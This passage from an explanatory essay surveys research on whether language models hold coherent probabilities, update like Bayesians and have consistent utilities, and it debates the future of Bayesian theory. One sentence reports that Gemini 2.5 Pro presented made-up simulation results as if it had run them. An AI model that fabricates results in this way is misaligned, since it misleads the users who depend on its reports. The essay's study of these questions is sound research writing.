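The two best models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with smaller gaps, either across models or when the same model reasoned for longer about a reworded version of the same question. All the models were nearly exact on simple problems that stated every number. The gaps were largest when a model had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers and combine several linked claims. Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 0.80 on these problems.

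Some of this is noise. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero when Potash reworded the questions, so asking several times and averaging the answers would help. More of Gemini's gaps persisted across rewordings. These gaps differed from problem to problem, so no single correction would remove them.

When a model's gap was above 0.5, its direct answer was on average two to five times as far from the truth as when the gap was below 0.1. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that disagree can't both be right, but it lets a user spot doubtful answers without knowing the truth. However, a large gap doesn't show which answer to drop. Gemini's direct answers tended to be worse than its averages, while for Haiku and DeepSeek the averages were worse.

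Models follow some textbook rules better than others. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models rated "A and B" more likely than A in at most 10% of cases. But in checks where a probability should change steadily with a dose, 28% to 33% of their probabilities moved in the wrong direction.

### Which number is the credence?

All these tests need a way to measure a model's probability, and different methods can disagree. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, they measured the probability in two ways, as the chance that the model's next word would be "yes" and as a number the model wrote out. The pairs summed to about 0.74 on average with the first method and about 1.05 with the second. With the first method, the model rejected both a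 statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

They also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a probability instead of text. The sums of its pairs differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.293 and 0.122 for the two readings of Qwen. Jev was the most coherent, but its errors were about five times as large as random variation between calls would explain.

Tests of a language model's stated probabilities don't show whether those probabilities guide its actions. An agent built on Qwen might act on either number, or on neither. A person's stated confidence can also differ from how they would bet, which is why Ramsey and Savage preferred to infer credences from choices.

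### Updating on evidence

Filbry and colleagues tested updating with invented proteins. They gave a model a prior over eight classes of protein and exact probabilities linking each class to the results of six experiments. The model chose experiments one at a time and stated new probabilities after each result. The researchers compared these probabilities with the correct Bayesian answers, and the model's final success with that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

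Without step-by-step reasoning, every model drifted far from the correct probabilities after a few experiments. By the end, they gave the true class a probability more than 30 percentage points below the Bayesian program's. With reasoning, the newer models' answers were almost exact, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the program throughout.

In a harder version, no formula could give the probabilities, so they had to be estimated by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation without being told, but it had no way to run one and sometimes reported made-up results as if it had. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

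These results show that a model can apply Bayes' rule when given the prior and the likelihoods. That is useful, but it is closer to solving a statistics problem than to revising its own opinions. In an experiment closer to opinion revision, the models played Twenty Questions about animals. Filbry and colleagues used each model's own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal to calculate what that model should believe. Reasoning helped here too, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

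Models may also update without stating probabilities, by predicting text differently after seeing examples. Filbry and colleagues report that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to approximate Bayesian inference if researchers train them for it. General-purpose models are less reliable. An agent using Laplace's rule that has seen two heads and a tail gives heads a probability of 3/5 regardless of their order. Fabian Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models' predictions can depend on the order, and Leon Chlon and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the models are Bayesian only on average across orders. Training models to imitate a Bayesian program can help. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Linlu Qiu and colleagues in which the improvement from such training carried over to new tasks.

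### Do the choices fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B". They then looked for utilities that would predict the answers. Their method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

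$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is better by 1 on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

More capable models fitted this pattern better. For the largest ones, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes as models became more capable. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. People who expect capable systems to become utility maximisers would predict roughly this. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's utilities implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

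The evidence on completeness is weak. Mazeika and colleagues treated a model as more complete if it chose more decisively, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" has no way to indicate that it has no preference. A better way to test for a gap in preferences would be to improve one option slightly and check whether the choices change, as with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, did something similar for a different purpose. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are coherent, a better version should never win less often than a worse one. These are the shares of comparisons that passed this test for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

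| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was not the most coherent. The test is strict, since an outcome fails against a rival if its win rate drops even once in seven steps, for example from 50% to 45%. A nearly indifferent model could fail by chance. Even so, the results suggest that a utility function can fit a fixed list of choices well without predicting the choices a model makes when the options change slightly.

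Models' preferences also depend on the context of the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. A rate of ten lives to one, for example, could become four to one or 25 to one. Critics who reran the original experiment also found that GPT-4o's preferences between nations became much weaker when the question stated who would die under each option.

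Results for moral dilemmas were mixed. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each made 12 sets of choices. Of the 60 sets, 36 each fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but no model had all 12 of its sets do so. A model may be switching between several rankings, an idea that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports. Each ranking could be transitive while the combined choices form a cycle, as can happen when a three-person board votes by majority.

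Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in *Sparks of Rationality* and found that models complied more often when they reasoned first. But in the tests of continuity and independence, the prompt told the models to maximise money, so a model could pass by calculating average payoffs correctly, whatever it would have preferred without the instruction. In other tests, a small reasoning model followed expected payoffs closely but almost never gambled once a prompt told it to feel afraid. It also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn.

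### Preferences without effort

If a model really valued some outcomes more than others, it might work harder to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94% of the models' choices in pairs not used for the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged best. Other models judged the work without seeing the promise.

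When a model worked for an outcome it ranked highly, its work beat the work it did for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. The models could have done better, because their work won 76.8% of the time when they were simply urged to try hard. The promised outcome did have some effect, since the work got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful.

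This is good evidence that a ranking inferred from "A" or "B" answers need not act as a motive. It doesn't show that the models have no preferences. Developers presumably want an assistant to work equally hard for every client, and a model with preferences could have learned to do that.

### Training for coherence

Part of the problem may come from how developers train language models. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, imagines a training text by two authors who disagree about some fact and write in different styles. A model that predicts this text as well as possible learns to answer like whichever author the question sounds like. If style identifies the author 70% of the time, the model gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in one style and 0.3 in the other. A trader can then buy a bet on the claim at 0.3, sell it at 0.7 and keep 0.4 whether or not the claim is true.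 More data won't fix this, because the model's predictions of the text are already as good as they can be. The model relies on style because style is evidence about the author in the training text, but a user's choice of style is not evidence about the fact.

One remedy is to penalise incoherence during training. Andrews proposes penalties based on theorems that give the exact conditions under which behaviour fits some prior or utility function. For probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed profit from the linear program. For preferences, he uses a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat about what an agent buys at different prices. Suppose an agent has 12 to spend each day. When coffee costs 1 and tea costs 2, it buys 2 coffees and 5 teas. When the prices are reversed, it buys 5 coffees and 2 teas. On each day it could have bought the other day's basket for only 9, so its choices imply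 that it prefers each basket to the other, and no sensible utility function explains both choices. The contradiction disappears only if we ignore anything that costs more than three quarters of the budget, so the penalty is one quarter.

A third penalty, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether some prior and utility function could together explain an agent's investments. None of these penalties requires human labels or correct answers, so developers could generate huge numbers of test questions. Andrews intends the penalties only to supplement other training.

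In Dragonevskiy's experiments, training small models against a trader that looked for profitable bets reduced their incoherence about negations roughly a hundredfold, but half the training runs collapsed into uninformative answers. Training for coherence alone allows this, because a model that gives every statement and its negation a probability of one half is coherent about negations but useless. Adding a term that rewarded calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things are true, prevented the collapse without making the models less accurate. At 7 billion parameters, though, near-perfect coherence mostly came with near-total confidence, which a trader that bets only on logical relations cannot penalize.

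Training a model for accuracy may also make it more coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which rewarding a model for correct forecasts reduced its incoherence, although coherence wasn't part of the reward.

The most ambitious plan to build a Bayesian system is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The system is meant to be safe because it makes honest predictions and doesn't pursue goals. As Potash describes it, one part, the Predictor, learns to approximate the Bayesian probability of any statement in ordinary language, including statements about the hidden causes of the data. Another part, the Explainer, proposes possible causes. The system can answer a question directly or by averaging over the proposed causes, and its training penalises inconsistent probabilities for those causes. With ideal training, the two methods would give the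 same answer.

In the ordinary models that Potash tested, averaging over causes was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases. These models lacked LawZero's kind of training, so the result doesn't count against the plan, but it suggests that averaging will help only if the training works, because asking again doesn't remove a persistent error. Even a well-trained Predictor would depend on its prior and on the Explainer. If the Explainer doesn't propose the true cause, the direct answer and the average could agree closely and both be wrong.

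## Should Bayesian theory be extended, kept as an ideal, or replaced?

No computer can follow all the Bayesian rules, and today's AI systems often break even the simpler ones. Many Bayesians answer that the theory describes an ideal that real agents can only approach. Yudkowsky compares it to a Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine with the highest efficiency physics allows. An engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives it off at 300 kelvin can turn at most 40% of that heat into work. Nobody can build an engine that good, but an engineer who knows the limit can tell how far a real one falls short. On this view, a method of reasoning works to the extent that it approximates Bayesian reasoning.

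"Approximates" is hard to define here because a tiny departure from the ideal can have a large effect. Suppose one robot starts with a credence of one in a million that a bridge has a certain fault, and another rounds this down to zero. Both then receive five independent warnings, each 18 times as likely if the fault is present as if it is absent. The first robot's credence rises to about 65%, while the second's stays at zero.

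Correcting an error can also make an agent do worse. Suppose the robot at the bridge makes two errors. It ignores how rare faults are, so after an alarm it thinks a fault is 95% likely. It also puts the loss from a fall at 10 instead of 100. These errors happen to cancel out, and the robot follows the best policy, which is to wait after an alarm and cross otherwise. If its designer corrects only the first error, the robot's credence in a fault after an alarm drops to the correct 15.4%. Crossing then seems to be worth about +6.9, so the robot crosses after an alarm when it should wait.

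Demski argues that an agent can't measure how far it is from the Bayesian ideal without first calculating that ideal. Coherence also doesn't determine which of two conflicting judgements to change. In one of Demski's examples, an agent values a prospect at 4.2, then splits it into two parts worth 1.1 and 3.4, which add up to 4.5. Most people would trust the more detailed estimate and raise the total to 4.5, but lowering the parts to add up to 4.2 would restore consistency just as well.

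Demski would rather have standards that a limited agent can fully meet. Computer scientists, for example, call a sorting method optimal when it meets a standard that real programs can reach. Game theory has moved a little in this direction. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by ignoring a shared signal, such as a traffic light. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that players who learn to make well-calibrated forecasts of one another end up in such an equilibrium. The learning rule is more useful to a player than the equilibrium because it also applies before the players reach equilibrium. Demski admits that agents can't always do without the ideal. Wald's theorem derives probabilities from the avoidance of dominated policies, but agents rarely find a change that is better in every respect, so they still need probabilities to make trade-offs.

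### Evidence that is less than certain

Some critics keep coherence but loosen the rule for learning. Conditionalisation makes an agent certain of what it has learned, and Jeffrey thought that experience seldom justifies this. Suppose the robot hears something through the wind and becomes 70% confident that it was the alarm. Jeffrey's rule averages the two credences the robot would have had if it were certain either way:

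$$Cr_{new}(H) = q\,Cr(H \mid E) + (1-q)\,Cr(H \mid \text{not-}E)$$

Here *q* is the new credence in the evidence, and when *q* is 1 the rule reduces to conditionalisation. The robot's credence in a fault would be 15.4% after a definite alarm and 0.1% after definite silence. With *q* at 0.7, its credence is 0.7 × 15.4% + 0.3 × 0.1%, or about 10.8%. This is above the tipping point of one in eleven, so the robot should wait. If it were only 50% confident that it had heard the alarm, its credence in a fault would be 7.7% and it should cross.

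The order in which evidence arrives can affect the result. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two claims, A and B, and is 80% confident that they are both true or both false. If one experience raises its credence in B to 0.6 and a second then raises its credence in A to 0.6, its credence in B ends up at about 0.62. In the reverse order, A ends up at about 0.62 and B at 0.6. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence avoids this by specifying how strongly each experience favours a claim instead of what the credence should become. If each experience is 1.5 times as likely when its claim is true as when it is false, both credences end up at about 0.66 in either order.

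A defender of conditionalisation can reply that the robot is certain that its microphone produced a particular signal, and can conditionalise on that to work out how likely the alarm was. Jeffrey doubted that a brain ever has a signal it can be certain of, since each stage of processing adds noise. The reply is stronger for a digital machine, which does eventually receive definite bits. But the robot's list of possibilities must then include every signal its microphone might produce and everything that might cause each one.

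Both rules also assume rigidity, the condition that learning about the alarm must not change the credence in a fault *given* an alarm. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) argues that this assumption is sometimes wrong, because an agent can learn that a claim is true and also change its view of what makes it true. The robot might hear the alarm and come to suspect that a passing lorry set it off. Yablo's "active conditioning" lets one experience change both the credence in an alarm and the credence in a fault given an alarm.

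### Changing one's mind by thinking

Jeffrey called his wider view radical probabilism. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* describes it as denying both that learning has an ideal, unbiased starting point and that only new certainties can justify a change of belief. Demski adopted the view because an agent can also learn by thinking. The agent's credences must still be coherent at each moment, but they may change without any observation.

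Lewis's Dutch book doesn't rule this out, because his bookmaker has to know in advance how the agent will respond to the evidence. A weaker requirement still applies, that an agent's credence today should equal the average credence it expects to have later. Demski applies it only to changes that come from a process the agent trusts. For example, someone about to take a drug that will convince them they can fly needn't believe now that they can. Demski told a reader that this exception doesn't follow from the axioms but is a sensible way to interpret them. Radical probabilism therefore depends on a separate account of good thinking.

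Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* examines why Bayesians came to think that conditionalisation was enough. The essay distinguishes an agent that follows the Bayesian rules from one that also endorses them. To endorse them, an agent needs further beliefs, such as that its prior is the best available, that it can learn nothing without observing, or that one of its hypotheses is the best. An agent can follow the rules and doubt all of these. Suppose it is unsure whether 8,051 is prime. It can reasonably prefer the credence that a factoring program would give, although it doesn't yet know what that credence is. (The program would find 83 × 97.)

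Demski's favourite example is an agent that watches a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads one third or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. Once the agent has seen ten more heads than tails, it is 99.9% confident that the coin favours heads, and would pay almost 0.67 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads and is worth 0.50. Later it will be just as confident that the coin favours tails, and it will keep switching forever. It would do better to keep the probability of each hypothesis at one half, or to add a fair coin to its list, but conditionalisation allows neither.

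However, an agent that was certain one of its two hypotheses was true would also be certain that it would settle on one of them. It would need some other reason for doubt before it could want a different rule. Demski suggests that it could record how often its predictions come true, since noticing poor calibration is usually easier than inventing a new hypothesis.

A reader asked what is left of Bayesianism. The hard part is deciding what the agent could have known, and therefore which bookmakers count, and the reader thought the betting argument didn't help with this at all. Demski answered that for logical induction, researchers came up with the ban on exploitation first and found the algorithm soon after. That is good evidence that the betting argument helps researchers find theories, but they still need to limit the bookmaker.

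### Models and degrees of truth

Ngo argued in 2024 that such revisions keep the wrong basic unit, the proposition that is either true or false. For example, the claim that the Earth is a sphere is nearly true, since the distance from the centre to sea level varies by only about 0.3%. But it also implies that there are no mountains, which sounds absurd. Ngo would instead assess the sphere as a model, which can be closer to the truth than a flat-Earth model and still be useless for planning a skiing trip.

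Ngo also argues that Bayesian theory omits most of the work of science, which is building models. One bit of evidence halves the possibilities, so thirty bits would pick out one theory from a billion. If every physicist with a doctorate had supplied one bit about how to unite quantum physics with general relativity, they would have solved the problem long ago. On this view, Bayesian theory covers the special case where somebody has already listed the hypotheses and only one of them is exactly true.

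Critics replied that degrees of truth don't help with these problems. If someone says that a shop is 500 metres away, it is more useful to ask how many metres off the figure might be than how true the statement is. A Bayesian can also treat the meaning of a vague sentence as another unknown. Even complete knowledge of the speaker's brain might leave some uncertainty about that meaning, just as the speeds of a finite number of gas particles leave some uncertainty about the temperature. Ngo answered that sometimes there is no meaning to find. For example, a person who predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years may never have considered whether people who had uploaded their minds to computers would count.

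Demski defended degrees of truth as a step in the right direction, partly because they let "this sentence is false" be half true. But Ngo concedes that nobody has a satisfactory definition of them. Machine learning scores a model by its errors, but the score depends on which data the tester chooses. The complaint about building models seems the stronger part of the case, and degrees of truth don't obviously help an agent build a model.

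### What an agent cannot represent

Ngo's more recent proposals concern Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that an agent can't express as probabilities. An early, mild proposal, in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, was that people adjust the credences they report when they may be asking the wrong question. For example, someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still report a 10% or 30% chance that they will, because the subject is so poorly understood.

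In 2026 Ngo called for a theory in which hypotheses have holes, regions that the agent can neither model nor control, and in which the agent decides how far to trust each hole. In one thought experiment, a person receives a letter from a superintelligent devil who wishes them harm and can affect their world only through the letter. Ngo would burn this letter, but thinks a similar one from an angel deserves repeated reading, so that it can change even the person's instincts and values. Standard Bayesian theory seems to recommend reading both, since free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that conditionalises.

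But that result assumes that reading affects only the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the devil's letter will manipulate it, causing a loss of 100, and otherwise expects to gain 1. Reading then has an expected value of −9.1, so under ordinary expected utility theory the agent should burn the letter. Readers made the related points that players in some games do better without information, and that a letter that could do little harm is safe to read whoever sent it. The example therefore challenges expected utility theory only if the agent can't estimate the chance of manipulation. In that case, Ngo's answer relies on trust, which Ngo admits is not yet a precise concept.

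A researcher in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, objected to the whole approach, distinguishing asymptotic theories from scale-free ones. Asymptotic theories, such as logical induction, describe what happens as an agent's computing power grows. Scale-free theories would apply to agents of every size, including single cells. The researcher expected clean mathematics only for asymptotic theories, because a cell survives on a collection of heuristics suited to its surroundings. Some people might predict their lives better with Tarot cards, but a theory of superintelligence needn't account for that.

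Ngo replied that a superintelligence is limited too, and might find its own equivalent of Tarot cards useful. Ngo's more serious point was that if all agents gain computing power together, each still faces rivals it can't fully model, so studying one agent's growth in isolation leaves out the most interesting part of its environment. The critic answered that asymptotic theories can include several growing agents, and that logical inductors can stay calibrated even when others have more computing power. Ngo's framework has no comparable theorems, which counts against it for now, because many plausible ideas about agents fail once somebody states them exactly. But guarantees that hold only in the limit don't determine how an agent with finite computing power should respond to a cleverer one today.

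### A law or a set of skills?

Ngo's earlier *Against strong bayesianism* is more sceptical, and disputes the claim that Bayesian theory is the ideal behind all good reasoning. Ngo begins with Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every answer in a gigantic table. If the table contained the best action for every situation, the machine would act perfectly, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works. Ngo thinks Solomonoff's predictor is similar, because simulating every possible universe is different from reasoning.

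In the essay, a character called Alice then tries to become more Bayesian. She asks whether she should ignore old evidence, consider every sceptical hypothesis, calculate her credences to many decimal places and stop testing predictions in advance. Bob, a Bayesian, tells her to do none of these things and to use common sense. Ngo concludes that the useful habits, such as starting from base rates, should each be judged on their own merits.

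One reader objected that scientists learn from limiting cases all the time. The laws of thermodynamics hold exactly only for infinitely many particles, but they describe real engines very well. Another replied that researchers still have to check each case, since the matrix multiplication methods that are fastest as matrices grow without bound are useless in practice.

A programmer described a case where Bayesian theory, used as an ideal, helped to find a mistake. A large company's spelling checker combined a prior with evidence, although nobody there still realised it. The formula raised two likelihoods to different powers, which someone had fitted to data. The programmer could see no good reason for the powers to differ, investigated, and found that the team was partly testing the program on its training data. Correcting this improved the results considerably. The final version, which worked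 best, used equal powers other than 1, so it still departed from Bayes' rule.

Other evidence fits the view that rationality is a collection of skills. One of Ngo's readers, who had worked as a data journalist for ten years, reported that explicit Bayesian calculation was very rarely useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "bounded rationality" now covers a wide range of accounts. A reader of Ngo's 2026 essay suggested that agents with the same goals need only a way to coordinate, which might be mathematically simple, while agents in conflict can invent new weapons and defences without end.

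*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* takes a middle position. It suggests that there may be several simple mathematical ways to be a mind, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility maximiser. Each could reinforce itself, because an agent that models itself on one gets better at imitating it. If so, there could be clean theories of rationality but no single one that every capable agent must approach.

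### Do designers need a general theory?

The positions imply different tests of progress.

| Position | What would count as progress |
|---|---|
| Keep the ideal | A limit on how much an agent loses by a given departure from it |
| Loosen the rules | Guarantees for a program that people can run, by a stated time |
| Change the basic units | Definitions of degree of truth or trust that are exact enough to prove theorems about |
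| Give up on a general theory | Methods that improve decisions in a particular field, whatever their origin |

Developers have built very capable language models without settling whether Bayesian theory should be extended, kept as an ideal or replaced, so they don't need a general theory to make a system work. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that sufficiently advanced AI will meet the standard of expected utility theory, and proposes alternatives that allow for limited computation and values that can't be compared. One critic of expected utility theory argued that it describes people, companies, states and language models badly, and preferred the information-theoretic model, which at least includes a penalty for computation. A defender replied with the usual Dutch book arguments.

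The case for a theory is stronger where testing is difficult. In their 2025 work on trust, Demski and colleagues study when an agent would leave its own later decisions alone, which designers would want to know before letting a system rewrite itself. Demski also thinks radical probabilism could be useful in training because it lets a teacher correct an agent's way of thinking directly. Such a correction is hard to represent as an observation about the world. Ngo thinks a theory of trust would help researchers describe what it would mean for a more intelligent agent to be on someone's side.

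In 2026 another of Ngo's readers compared the problem to designing rockets. General relativity is too abstract to help much and the structure of metals is too detailed, but the rocket equation relates final speed to fuel for every rocket that carries its own fuel. The reader expected a useful theory of agents to have a similar, intermediate level of detail. So far, the general theorems are of little help in understanding the systems people build, and most of the practical methods aren't guaranteed to work outside the cases people have tested.
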